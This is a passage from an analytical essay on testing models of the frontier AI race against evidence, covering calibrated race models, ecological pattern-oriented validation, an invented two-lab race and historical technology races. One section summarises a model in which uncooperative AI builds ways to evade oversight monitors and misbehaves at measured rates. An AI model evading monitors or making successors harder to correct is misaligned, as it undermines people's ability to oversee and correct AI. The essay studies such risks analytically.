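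Whether this counts as a test depends partly on the failures, because a model that could fit every combination of inputs would exclude nothing. To Gan's credit, the paper reports them. The model also fails for some values that people actually believe. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, below the limit, and forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, a range that includes the 13-month limit. Gan answers the first point by arguing that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk.

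I would call these consistency checks, which are weaker than a test against evidence.

Nobody has observed a takeoff or measured its danger, so no observation has yet fallen in the range the model rules out. The limits also depend on the assumptions. Halving the discount rate would lower the 11.8% limit to about 6%. When the takeoff is short, only the 50% target fails. If κ stays at 0.075, the model still produces a race, with labs putting 95% of their compute into research. A nine-month takeoff in which labs kept their research shares near 50% would violate the 13-month limit and show that this version of the model, with its 75% danger, is wrong whatever the value of κ.

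### A model fitted to public data

EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a model in 2026 that relies more on measurement. It describes a race between overseers and the AI they oversee. AI increasingly does the work of building new AI, and some of that work is uncooperative, meaning it makes later systems harder to oversee or correct. Cooperative AI and people produce monitoring tools, while uncooperative AI produces ways to evade them.

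Its inputs fall into the same four kinds:

- OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning and Google DeepMind's simulated tests suggest an observed misbehavior rate of 1% to 5%, and EleutherAI uses 2.5%. Scores published with Anthropic's models suggest that known kinds of misbehavior halve about every four months.
- EleutherAI judges that monitors catch about half of all misbehavior, with a range of 30% to 90%. The true rate is then 5%, or anything from 2.8% to 8.3% across the range.
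- It assumes that uncooperative AI passes on its traits as effectively as cooperative AI does, and that evasion has a twofold advantage over monitoring. It admits to having no strong reason for choosing two.
- It fits leakage, the rate at which cooperative developers accidentally produce uncooperative AI, so that the model reproduces today's misbehavior. The result is 0.062.

The match with today's misbehavior is therefore no more evidence for this model than the 50% research share is for Gan's. Labs also can't easily judge the danger from the rate of misbehavior they observe. In one of EleutherAI's illustrations, leakage is 0.47 and nearly 40% of AI labor is already uncooperative, but monitors catch only 7% of it, so labs observe a rate of about 2.5%. EleutherAI considers 7% implausibly low but has no direct estimate of how much monitors catch.

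With the central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, far above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Halving leakage brings it below 10%. To reflect this uncertainty, EleutherAI draws seven parameters from wide ranges and finds that the share stays below 10% in 35% of the sampled futures. This is more informative than a single forecast, but the 35% depends on the ranges. 18% of the draws for leakage from AI come from a tail between 0.22 and 0.95, and making that tail thinner would raise the 35%.

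EleutherAI names some predictions that could prove wrong. Its race model implies that newer audits should find more misbehavior in the same old AI model, and Anthropic's published scores tend to rise in this way. This is only mild support, because any race model in which auditing tools improve would imply the same. A riskier prediction is that observed misbehavior will bend upward if efforts to detect and fix it stay constant. Testing this requires defining constant effort in advance.

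### What illustrative numbers are good for

Gan states that the baseline describes a scenario and doesn't estimate the risk. One use of such numbers is to show magnitudes that a verbal argument can't. Most people would accept that both the contest and the hazard externality speed up a race. In Gan's 75% case, labs would put 0.33% of their compute into research without the contest, 3.1% without the externality, and 50% with both. The two effects multiply because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize.

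EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* also argues that an explicit model lets people debate particular parameters instead of general intuitions, and shows what each estimate would imply. For example, two people who disagree about losing control of AI can find out whether their disagreement is about leakage, and whether it is large enough to change the predicted outcome.

Illustrative calibration can also show which number is worth measuring. In the companion paper, Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from capability research sacrifices less in every case once research uses more than about 64% of compute. This answer depends on research's share of compute, which can be measured, and stays the same when the chance of catastrophe is lowered from 75% to 25%. According to Anthropic's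 accounts, at least 62% of its compute spending went to uses other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, although these figures include free users and internal use. The conclusion also depends on an assumption about how quickly customers' benefit from extra compute tails off, which would be the next thing to measure.

This works only if readers keep a model's results tied to its assumptions. Gan does so by concluding that "in the model" the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, does not slow the race. Reporting that a common rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, without saying that the figures come from an example, would present them as a forecast.

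### An audit checklist

1. Mark every input as measured, judged, assumed or fitted.
2. Trace each judgment to the person who first made it, and check what question they were answering.
3. Find the target behind each fitted number, and don't count a match with that target as a success.
4. Change the inputs that nobody can measure and refit the model. If it fits equally well, report the full range of conclusions.
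5. Look for inputs that the model cannot fit, and ask whether anyone could observe that the world is like that.
6. Choose an output that the modeler didn't use in the fitting, and write down what result would count against the model.
7. Restate the main conclusion as a sentence beginning with "if".

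## Testing a model against several patterns at once

One successful prediction is weak support for a race model, because quite different models can make the same prediction. Ecologists have a similar problem, since they can rarely experiment on a whole forest or animal population and get most of their evidence from scattered field studies. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) describes a strategy of requiring a model to reproduce several patterns at once. Its examples include agent-based models, which simulate each tree or animal separately, so that larger patterns emerge from what the individuals do. A race model can simulate labs in the same way. Economists do something similar with history-friendly models, which aim to reproduce the past of a particular industry.

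Pattern-oriented validation means rejecting models and parameter values that fail to reproduce several different patterns at once. It has five steps:

1. State what the model is for, and choose patterns that bear on that purpose at different scales. In a race, these could be the conduct of one lab, the gap between two labs and the state of the whole industry.
2. Decide how closely a simulation must match each pattern.
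3. Write down rival theories of how the actors decide, and put each into an otherwise identical model.
4. Simulate each theory with many parameter values, and reject whatever misses a pattern.
5. Compare the survivors with observations that nobody used to build or fit the model.

*From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska et al., 2021) calls a pattern strong if it clearly indicates the process behind it, and weak if many processes could have produced it. Several weak patterns together can be as informative as one strong pattern. This is encouraging for modelling AI races, where strong patterns are scarce.

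### Beech forests, fish schools and trout

Grimm and colleagues describe a model of natural beech forests in central Europe, which are mosaics of patches at different stages of growth. A model can produce a mosaic without representing tree height, but the modelers also wanted each stage to have its typical layers of tall and short trees, so they had to include height and competition for light. The richer model then realistically predicted the ages of canopy trees and the locations of very old, large trees, although nobody had used either pattern to build it.

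In another example, researchers compared eleven theories of how fish form schools. In some, a fish responds to a single neighbor, and in others it averages the influence of several. Real schools are compact, and their members swim in nearly the same direction. The averaging theories reproduced both features best, so observations of whole schools helped the researchers infer how individual fish behave.

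The trout example shows most clearly how rejection works. In *Analysis of habitat-selection rules using an individual-based model*, Railsback and Harvey (2002) tested three rules for where trout feed in a stream. Each day, depending on the rule, the simulated fish moved to the place with the fastest growth, the best chance of surviving the day, or the highest "expected maturity". Expected maturity is the chance of surviving the next 90 days, multiplied by the fraction of reproductive size the fish would reach by then. Railsback and Harvey calibrated the model to growth and survival at a Californian creek, then tested each rule against six patterns from the literature.

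| Pattern in real trout | Growth | Daily survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best feeding place, and the next largest takes over when it is gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the stream's edge during a flood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young fish use shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
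| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Adults accept more danger when food is scarce | No | No | Yes |

The flood pattern ruled out none of the rules, because moving to the edge improved both growth and survival. The competition pattern ruled out the survival rule and the predator pattern ruled out the growth rule, so these two weak patterns alone would have left only expected maturity. The last pattern helps explain why the simpler rules fail. When Railsback and Harvey cut the food supply by two thirds, fish that maximized growth stayed where they were, because it was still the best place to feed. Under expected maturity, future starvation became a threat, so four of the five fish immediately moved to a place with more food and twice the daily risk of death.

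Expected maturity beat the two alternatives that Railsback and Harvey tried. A rule that they didn't try might also reproduce all six patterns.

### Testing a large model after the fact

Analysts of race models will often have to test a model that someone else built. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, tested a simulation of field voles that researchers had used for about a decade without a formal set of tests. They adjusted 17 parameters to match four sets of patterns, which covered the age and sex structure of a Finnish population, densities in different habitats, movements in a Swedish meadow, and population cycles. This took about 48,000 runs of half an hour to twelve hours each.

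Testing the model against more than one set of data exposed a mistake. Topping and colleagues first simulated the Finnish voles in a uniform block of good habitat. The model matched the Finnish data well, but the same parameters gave completely unacceptable densities elsewhere, mainly because of the death rate of voles that left home. The researchers then rebuilt the Finnish island's landscape from Google Earth images and tourist descriptions and refitted the model. They also changed some of its rules, for example by letting a male evict only males at least 30 days younger.

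The final model matched the patterns fairly well, with densities off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But Topping and colleagues had used all four sets in the fitting, so the match is only a calibration. They came closest to validation by comparing fitted values, such as territory sizes, with field measurements. The values agreed well, although a search that starts from an existing model's parameters may end near them anyway. In *Modelling Skylarks (Alauda arvensis) to Predict Impacts of Changes in Land Management*, Topping, Odderskær and Kahlert (2013) went a little further with a model of farmland birds that also matched several properties outside the formal test.

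The vole researchers searched for parameter values partly by hand and couldn't rule out that others would fit better. Yip, Smith-Roberge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating spatiotemporal models of microbial communities to microscopy data*, warn that manual fitting is unlikely to be thorough when a model has many parameters. Changing how often male voles tried to kill young made no difference to the fit, so the patterns couldn't test that part of the model. Topping and colleagues kept infanticide in the model because biologists know it happens. For the same reason, a race modeler might keep theft between labs in a model even if none of the chosen patterns depends on it.

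The revision's effect depended on how the model was used. Simulated vole densities in the best habitats often doubled, while several assessments of harm from pesticides hardly changed.

### An invented race

The following race is invented, and so are its patterns. Two labs have safety levels between 0 and 1, and a lab with safety level s makes 1 − s units of progress a year. One lab is a unit ahead. Each year the follower also closes a fraction, d, of the lead through diffusion, the spread of capability by routes such as publication, copying and hiring. There are three possible rules for how labs set their pace:

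- **Steady:** both labs keep their safety level at 0.5.
- **Cautious leader:** the leader adds b to its safety level for each unit of lead, and the follower stays at 0.5.
- **Gambling follower:** the follower subtracts b for each unit it is behind, and the leader stays at 0.5.

Under the steady rule, the lead shrinks by the fraction d in a year. Under the other two, it shrinks by d + b, because either the leader slows down by b or the follower speeds up by b. If b and d are both 0.25, the lead halves in a year under those two rules.

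An analyst draws 10,000 pairs of b and d uniformly at random from 0 to 0.5 and tries every pair with each rule. The table gives the expected share of pairs that match each pattern.

| Invented pattern | Steady | Cautious leader | Gambling follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The lead shrinks by 40% to 60% in a year | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| B. The leader's safety level is 0.15 to 0.35 above the follower's | 0% | 40% | 40% |
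| C. The follower's safety level is within 0.05 of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| D. Diffusion alone closes 15% to 35% of the lead in a year | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All four | 0% | 12% | 0% |

About 1,200 draws match all the patterns under the cautious-leader rule, and none do under the other rules. The steady rule can't produce pattern B. It also can't match A and D together, because d would have to be at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.35 for D. The gambling-follower rule can match any of the patterns alone, but it can't match B and C together, because b would have to be at least 0.15 for B and at most 0.05 for C.

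Without pattern C, the analyst could not choose between the cautious leader and the gambling follower. Each would keep the same 1,200 draws, because the lead shrinks equally fast whether the leader slows down or the follower speeds up. More precise data on the lead would therefore not help. Modelers use the term equifinality when different mechanisms produce the same pattern. Gallagher and colleagues give the example of a simple model of wolves and sheep that reproduces the familiar predator-prey cycles but ignores age, body condition and social structure, which all affect real populations.

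The choice of mechanism can greatly change the forecast. With b at 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.75 if leaders are cautious and 0.5 if followers gamble. If the safety level is the leader's chance of avoiding disaster, as in the Armstrong model, and the leader wins while still a unit ahead, the chance of disaster is 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

Within the surviving rule, the test also narrows the range for the chance of disaster with a cautious leader. Before the test, b could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so that chance was between 0% and 50%. After the test, it is between 15% and 35%. All of this narrowing comes from pattern B. None of the patterns tests the assumption that safety levels translate directly into chances of disaster.

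### Why correlated patterns add little

Patterns B and D are independent under the cautious-leader rule because B depends only on b and D only on d. Each keeps 4,000 of the 10,000 draws, and together they keep 1,600.

Now suppose the analyst replaces D with another pattern in the leader's conduct, which requires a leader half a unit ahead to have a safety level 0.08 to 0.18 above the follower's. This pattern also keeps 4,000 draws, but B keeps 3,800 of the same draws. Applied after B, the independent pattern D removes another 2,400 draws, while the correlated pattern removes only 200.

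Ten tests of AI capability may amount to little more than one pattern if the same lab leads on all of them for the same reason. An analyst can check for this overlap by counting how many draws that match one pattern also match another.

But Topping and colleagues point out that a modeler may be able to match each of several unrelated patterns by adjusting a different parameter. If four patterns each have their own parameter, and a draw has a 40% chance of matching each, about 256 of the 10,000 draws will match all four. Such patterns narrow the range of parameter values but cannot show that the rule is wrong. In the invented race, the gambling-follower rule fails because B and C depend on the same parameter and require different values of it.

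### Tolerance, weights and the number of patterns

The result can depend on the tolerance, which is how close a match must be. If the analyst accepts a follower's safety level within 0.2 of 0.5, rather than within 0.05, about 250 draws survive under the gambling-follower rule. The cautious-leader rule still has 1,200, so the gambling-follower rule is no longer rejected outright but is outnumbered by about five to one. Narrowing the accepted range for pattern A to 45–55% would cut the cautious-leader rule's surviving draws from 1,200 to 700.

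Tolerances should reflect the uncertainty in the observations, because a good model can fail a very narrow tolerance simply by not matching noise. Deciding what counts as a match still requires some judgment. In the trout study, simulated young fish following the expected maturity rule moved to shallower water when predators were present, but the average speed of the water they used rose only from 20.5 to 21 centimeters a second. Railsback and Harvey counted this as a match because their simulated stream, unlike the channel in an earlier experiment, had plenty of slow shallow water. A stricter scorer might have counted only five of the six patterns as matches.

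Analysts also have to measure the simulation in the same way as the real system. Topping and colleagues counted young voles in the simulation only if they were born near the simulated traps, as in the field study. If outsiders can see only the models that labs release, an analyst should likewise measure leads in the simulation by comparing only released models.

Some modelers add up weighted scores instead of rejecting every draw that misses a pattern. With equal weights, the gambling follower could score 75% by matching A, B and D. If C counted for only 10%, the score would rise to 90%, even though C is the only pattern that separates this rule from the cautious leader. Gallagher and colleagues suggest giving more weight to patterns that are strong or closely related to the model's purpose.

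There is no standard number of patterns to test against, but if there are too few, many models can match them. Gallagher and colleagues recommend keeping some patterns out of the fitting to use as tests. They cite a study that calibrated 11 parameters of an elephant model on one population and tested the result on other family groups. A race modeler could fit a model to data from some labs and test it on the rest.

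### The statistical version

Approximate Bayesian computation is a statistical version of this filtering. The analyst gives each parameter a starting probability distribution, runs the model many times and keeps the runs whose output is closest to the data. The parameter values in those runs approximate the probability distribution updated on the data.

Van der Vaart, Beaumont and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration and evaluation of individual-based models using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, tried this on an earthworm model with 14 parameters. They compared a million runs with 160 measurements of growth and reproduction, and kept the closest 100. This narrowed the ranges of only seven parameters. Of the remaining seven, three were correlated with other parameters, much as the lead and enmity are in the Armstrong model, and the data could not constrain the other four. Race models with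 as many parameters and fewer measurements would probably do no better.

The same method can compare models. If two models start out equally credible and the analyst runs both equally often, the ratio of their accepted runs shows how much the data favor one over the other. The five-to-one result in the invented race can be read this way. Van der Vaart and colleagues compared models this way to show that theirs needed its detailed account of how earthworms use energy.

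The drawback of keeping the closest 100 runs is that 100 will be kept even if every run fits poorly. In the earthworm study, no set of parameters closely matched all four experiments. An analyst should check both which model the kept runs came from and how closely they fit.

### Flexible models and convenient patterns

A model with enough free parameters can match almost anything. Suppose a modeler combines the rules in the invented race, so that the leader adds one amount to its safety level and the follower subtracts another. This model can imitate all three rules, so it passes the test whenever any of them does. But only about 120 of 10,000 draws of its parameter values match all four patterns, a tenth as many as for the cautious leader. A modeler who reports only that some parameter values work would hide this difference.

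A modeler can choose a rule to fit a known pattern, just as they can tune a parameter to fit it. The cautious-leader rule keeps followers at 0.5, so it always matches pattern C. That match is not evidence for the model if the modeler wrote the rule after seeing how followers behave. Gallagher and colleagues advise testing models only on patterns that emerge from the simulation.

Modelers can also choose patterns because their model fits them. A poor model with a 20% chance of matching each pattern would match four out of 20 on average, and a paper that mentioned only those four would make the model look perfect. To prevent this, modelers can publish the full list of patterns, tolerances and weights before the first run, and report every failure afterwards. Having someone who doesn't know the model's results choose the list would be better still.

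## Comparing race models with historical technology races

Past technology races have known outcomes, so an analyst can check a race model against them. But it is easy to pick a case that supports a view already held, such as the atomic bomb to show that racing is dangerous or disk drives to show that it is harmless. An analyst therefore needs to choose cases for reasons unrelated to how the races turned out.

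### Choosing comparison cases

A good comparison case resembles the AI race in the features that a model's results depend on. Five matter in most race models:

- The gap between winning and losing, which is enmity, e, in the Armstrong model.
- Whether a disaster harms every competitor or only the one that caused it.
- Whether rivals can see each other's progress, which raises the risk in some models and lowers it in others.
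- Whether a lead compounds, so that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.
- The number of competitors.

Sharing the danger raises the stakes and also gives the follower more reason to overtake, because the leader's mistakes would hurt it too. In the Armstrong model's worked case, the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, so the leader chooses safety of 0.4. Now suppose that a failure ruins only the winner, and the follower gets 0.5 whether the leader succeeds or fails. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to 0.2 below the leader's, so overtaking benefits it only if the leader's safety is above 0.7. The leader can therefore choose 0.7, and the chance of failure falls from 60% to 30%. A race in which each firm bears its own failures could therefore look careful and still be poor evidence about AI.

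The table shows how six past races score on the five features. In structural biology, teams compete to be first to publish a protein's structure.

| Case | Gap between winning and losing | Danger shared? | Progress visible? | Does a lead compound? | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk drives, 1977–1999 | Sales of one generation of drives | No | Largely | Little | Dozens at a time |
| Drug discovery | Patents, though rivals also learn | No | Partly | Little | At least ten large firms |
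| Protein structures | About a fifth of citations | No | No | Little | Often one team, sometimes several |
| Mainframe computers | Near-monopoly | No | Yes, once on sale | Strongly | A handful at first |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Possibly the war | Feared, then dismissed | No | For a few years | Two, as American planners saw it |
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Military advantage | Yes, through nuclear war | Poorly | Little | Two |
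| AI, as race models describe it | Very large | Usually | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Two or more |

These judgments are rough, and none of the finished races matches the last row in every column. But a race can test a single claim without matching in all of them. The protein structure race suits claims about rivals who can't see each other, and the mainframe race suits claims about leads that compound.

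### Trailing firms in the disk-drive industry

Several race models imply that followers behave differently from leaders. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. The analysis controlled for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Firms may have less reason to watch a particular rival under these conditions.

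Later research on the storage density of drives also found leapfrogging. Firms with the most advanced technology in one year were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind them. However, lagging firms survived longer than they would in a winner-take-all race, and progress resembled a random process that favored leaders only on average.

Leaders may be slow partly because a new product takes sales from their old one. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) tried to measure how much this matters for makers of disk drives, which shrank from 14 inches to 2.5 inches over five generations. Only about half of the firms that made one size ever moved to the next, and those that did were about two years later than new entrants.

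Incumbents might have been slow because innovation cost them more, because they feared losing old sales, or both. They also had a reason to hurry, since an early move could discourage rivals. Igami separated these motives with a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998:

1. Prices and quantities showed how readily buyers replaced old drives with new ones.
2. From this demand, Igami inferred production costs and the profits firms would earn with any number of competitors.
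3. A search then found the innovation costs that best explained when real firms entered, innovated or left.
4. Finally, Igami reran the industry with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

Incumbents were slow to innovate despite having substantially lower innovation costs than entrants, and fear of losing old sales explained at least 51% of the delay. A model that attributed the delay to bureaucratic inertia could therefore have matched the dates and been largely wrong about the cause.

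Igami could estimate what Gan had to assume for AI because the industry's records cover 178 firms over 23 years, along with prices and shipments. The 51% still depends on the model's assumption that firms look ahead with rational expectations.

These findings support race models in which followers try harder. They don't show that followers take more risk, because innovating more in this industry meant releasing a better drive sooner, and none of this research measured whether trailing firms tested their drives less. The mechanism may also be weaker in AI, because a lab whose current model would lose its customers to a rival within months has few old sales to protect.

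### Research spending at ten drug companies

Many race models assume that rivals respond to each other. If they do, more spending by one firm should lead to more by the others. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested for this using internal data on individual research programs at ten major drug companies.

Several firms can increase spending at the same time without racing each other. If a university discovers a promising target for heart drugs, two companies might each add $10 million to their heart research without knowing what the other is spending. Cockburn and Henderson found that spending was only weakly correlated across firms after they accounted for common responses to outside events. An analyst of AI labs would have to make the same correction, since cheaper chips or a new research method could raise every lab's budget.

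The second finding is that the drug companies' research was more productive when their rivals got better results, which Cockburn and Henderson interpret as knowledge spilling over from one firm to another. This is harder to reconcile with a winner-take-all race, where a rival's discovery uses up an opportunity and so should make a firm's own research less productive. A race model without diffusion would wrongly predict a negative relationship.

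Cockburn and Henderson conclude only that the more extreme models of wasteful racing probably describe drug discovery poorly. They don't claim to have ruled out strategic behavior, because theorists have found strategic explanations for a wide variety of conduct. Still, this modest result counts against applying a simple model of action and reaction to any industry with rival research programs.

### Rushed work in structural biology

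Drug companies and disk-drive makers left good records of how much effort they made, but not of how cautious they were. The closest measured analogue to cutting corners on safety comes from structural biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models scientists who cannot see their rivals' progress and must decide when to publish. Waiting improves the work but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

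Hill and Stein tested whether proteins with more scientific potential attract more races, using 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of each structure's quality. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts known beforehand, such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race with another team than those at the 10th.

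The table gives the main results. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely quality typically varies between structures.

| Comparison | Time to completion | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential structures | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 SD lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in less competitive groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 SD lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 SD lower |
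| Survey: a rival is likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

The first row alone is weak evidence, because important proteins might be harder to work on. Controlling for molecule size shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to cover a wide range of proteins and care less about being first. Only 19% of their structures appear in a publication, compared with 83% of those from other groups. Quality also fell with potential in the structural-genomics groups, but less steeply. The second row subtracts this smaller decline, assuming that harder proteins would be harder for everyone.

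Comparing the groups' average completion times would have been misleading. The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner than the others, largely because they often didn't write a paper, so the scientists with the least reason to race would have looked the most rushed. The relevant comparison is how each group's behavior changed as the prize grew.

Structures that turned out to be in a race were only about 0.02 SD worse than the rest, which at first seems to contradict the theory. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, while the archive records only the rivals that actually appeared. To approximate this threat, they compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with other proteins. This comparison works only if human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason, and they were, if anything,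 slightly less complex.

The survey avoids that problem by assigning the threat of a rival at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was probably working on it and others that nobody was. The first group planned to finish about a third sooner and to do slightly fewer checks. They also surveyed researchers in other fields, for a total of 8,237 responses, and found that the threat shortened planned timelines in every field and lowered planned quality in nearly all. Because the projects were imaginary, I'd put more weight on the archive for the size of the effect and on the survey for its cause.

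The prize in these scientific races was fairly small. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lose a race get 21% fewer citations. If citations are the payoff, enmity (the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins) is only about 0.2. Scientists may have acted as if it were higher, since Kellogg Insight (2025), a business-school publication, describes their fears of being scooped as exaggerated.

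Later teams recovered about 75% of the lost quality by solving many of the same structures again. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### States that misjudged their rivals

Governments have raced for larger prizes, often with worse information. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared Germany would build one first. By 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, and their project stayed small. American investigators found evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued, and its first test took place two months after Germany's surrender. Physicists on the project also considered a possible danger to everyone, that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated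 that it couldn't, and went ahead.

The missile gap was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. By then the United States was ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

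A state may also not believe that its rival has stopped. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a ban in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. Former officials later said that many people in the program had assumed the Americans were cheating. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that racing can continue if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, although the Soviet leadership may have had other reasons for expanding the program.

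In the Armstrong model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.5 ahead, which is enough for complete safety. If it believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose safety of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster in a race it could have won safely. Someone who tested the model with the true lead would predict no rush, see the leader rush, and wrongly conclude that the model had failed. A fair test uses each side's estimates at the time, which means going back to the intelligence reports instead of later histories.

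### Replaying the history of the computer industry

*History-Friendly models* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) presents the history-friendly approach as a response to economic models that had passed their tests too easily. Quite different models could reproduce the same stylized facts, which are broad regularities stated without their exceptions. The paper's model was meant to reproduce something harder, the sequence of events in the computer industry. IBM came to dominate mainframes, kept its lead when the technology changed, and then won a substantial share of the personal computer market without dominating it.

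In the simulation, each firm starts with a random budget and its own fixed direction of research, which may favor cheaper computers or more powerful ones. Buyers consider a computer's merit, its maker's market share and its maker's advertising. Sales pay for research, which leads to better computers and more sales. Customer loyalty adds to the leading firm's advantage, so a small early lead can grow until it is almost impossible for other firms to catch up. Microprocessors arrive partway through and make personal computers possible.

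With their standard settings, Malerba and colleagues obtained a history like IBM's. They then changed the settings to see when the history would diverge:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mainframe buyers care less about market share | The mainframe market becomes much less concentrated |
| Microprocessors arrive earlier | New firms enter before anyone dominates, and the firm in IBM's role wins little of the personal computer market |
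| Research budgets and advertising matter more, and entering the new market is cheaper | The firm in IBM's role dominates personal computers too |

The runs that diverged from IBM's history are at least as informative as the replication. If every setting had reproduced that history, the match would not have helped identify its causes. In the model, the outcome depends on customer loyalty and timing, so a historian could look for evidence of both.

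The timing of policy also matters in the model. Malerba and colleagues simulated a regulator that splits the leading mainframe firm in two after it reaches 75% of the market. If the regulator acts within a year, the market soon becomes concentrated again. If it waits five years, a new monopolist takes longer to emerge, and if it waits ten, one of the two halves takes over. If it waits 20, too little is left to discover for either half to pull ahead. In a race model where leads compound, the effect of slowing the leader might also depend on when the policy starts.

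Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, doubts that the replication proves much. The modelers decide in advance how good each technology can become, and they give microprocessors far more room for improvement, so in Windrum's view the end point is "hard-wired from the outset". They also give no data showing that customer loyalty was stronger in mainframes than in personal computers. In the terms of the earlier audit, this difference in loyalty is an assumed input on which the match depends.

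Windrum also objects that the choice of IBM is arbitrary, since different runs would count as replications if the target were a history of Microsoft or Hewlett-Packard. The history is also disputed. In the model, IBM enters personal computers through a new division that operates independently, but Windrum denies that IBM used a spin-off company. Reproducing one disputed account of one firm is therefore a weak test of a model. Windrum suggests generalizing from a large collection of case histories, much as botanists classified species for centuries before Darwin explained them.

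*History friendly models*, a retrospective by Capone, Malerba and colleagues (2019), comes closest to a reply. It presents the method mainly as a check on logic. A verbal explanation of an industry can be persuasive even if its parts don't fit together, and a simulation shows whether the proposed causes could produce the outcome. By then, researchers had built similar models of drugs, synthetic dyes, memory chips and mobile phones, which partly provide the collection of histories that Windrum wanted.

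Capone and colleagues also tested whether their model of the computer industry was sensitive to the number of early entrants, raising it from six to 100. One firm still came to dominate the mainframe market, but with many early entrants, that firm was more often one of the later microprocessor firms. The monopoly therefore didn't depend on starting with six entrants. But if Windrum is right that the outcome is built into the model, a monopoly would also be expected whatever the number of entrants. I think the reply successfully defends testing explanations for consistency. It doesn't make the replication good evidence that the model could forecast another industry or race.

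### Whether the findings carry over to AI

The races historians have recorded are a selected sample. Suppose rivals cut corners in 20 of 100 races. Historians write about 10 of those 20, because something dramatic happened, and about four of the other 80. Corner-cutting would then appear in 10 of the 14 recorded races, or 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

Large archives reduce selection bias. The Protein Data Bank includes structures that never led to a paper, and Igami's records include disk-drive makers that failed. The choice of industry can still introduce bias. Economists study disk drives partly because the industry's leaders fell so often, and Igami calls it the "canonical case" of creative destruction. To estimate how often leaders lose their place, an analyst would need to draw industries from a list compiled without regard to whether their leaders fell.

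Even if Hill and Stein's finding is unbiased, it may depend on local conditions. They name three: researchers can tell which projects are promising, losing carries a real penalty, and less time means lower quality. The first two seem plausible for frontier AI. The third probably holds for safety testing, where an extra month allows more tests. It may not hold for safety research if progress there depends on occasional breakthroughs, because a lab could then wait for months and learn little. A race model that assumes all safety work improves steadily with time goes beyond the evidence from biology.

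The size of the effect transfers even less well, because a drop of 0.4 SD in the quality of a protein structure has no equivalent in the Armstrong model's safety level, s, or in the chance of a catastrophe. The direction of the effect does carry over, as does the finding that a modest prize was enough to produce it.

A modeler can test whether a model transfers between races before applying it to AI. The modeler fits it to one past race, such as disk drives, then changes only the features that differ in a second race, such as the visibility of rivals and the size of the prize, and predicts what happened there without refitting anything else. If the model needs new parameters for each industry, there is little reason to trust it for AI, where there is no outcome yet to fit.

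Even a model that passed would have been tested mostly on races where a failure harmed only the competitor that failed. The nuclear cases come closest to a shared catastrophe, but the catastrophe didn't happen, and neither case provides a measure of caution like the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank. In the worked case at the start of this section, sharing the danger raised the chance of disaster from 30% to 60%. An analyst can't check that step against any of these historical cases.

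## Facts about frontier AI competition since 2022 that a model should reproduce

Frontier AI labs have competed publicly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and researchers have measured parts of that competition. If a race model can't reproduce their findings, we should put little trust in what it predicts about the rest of the race.

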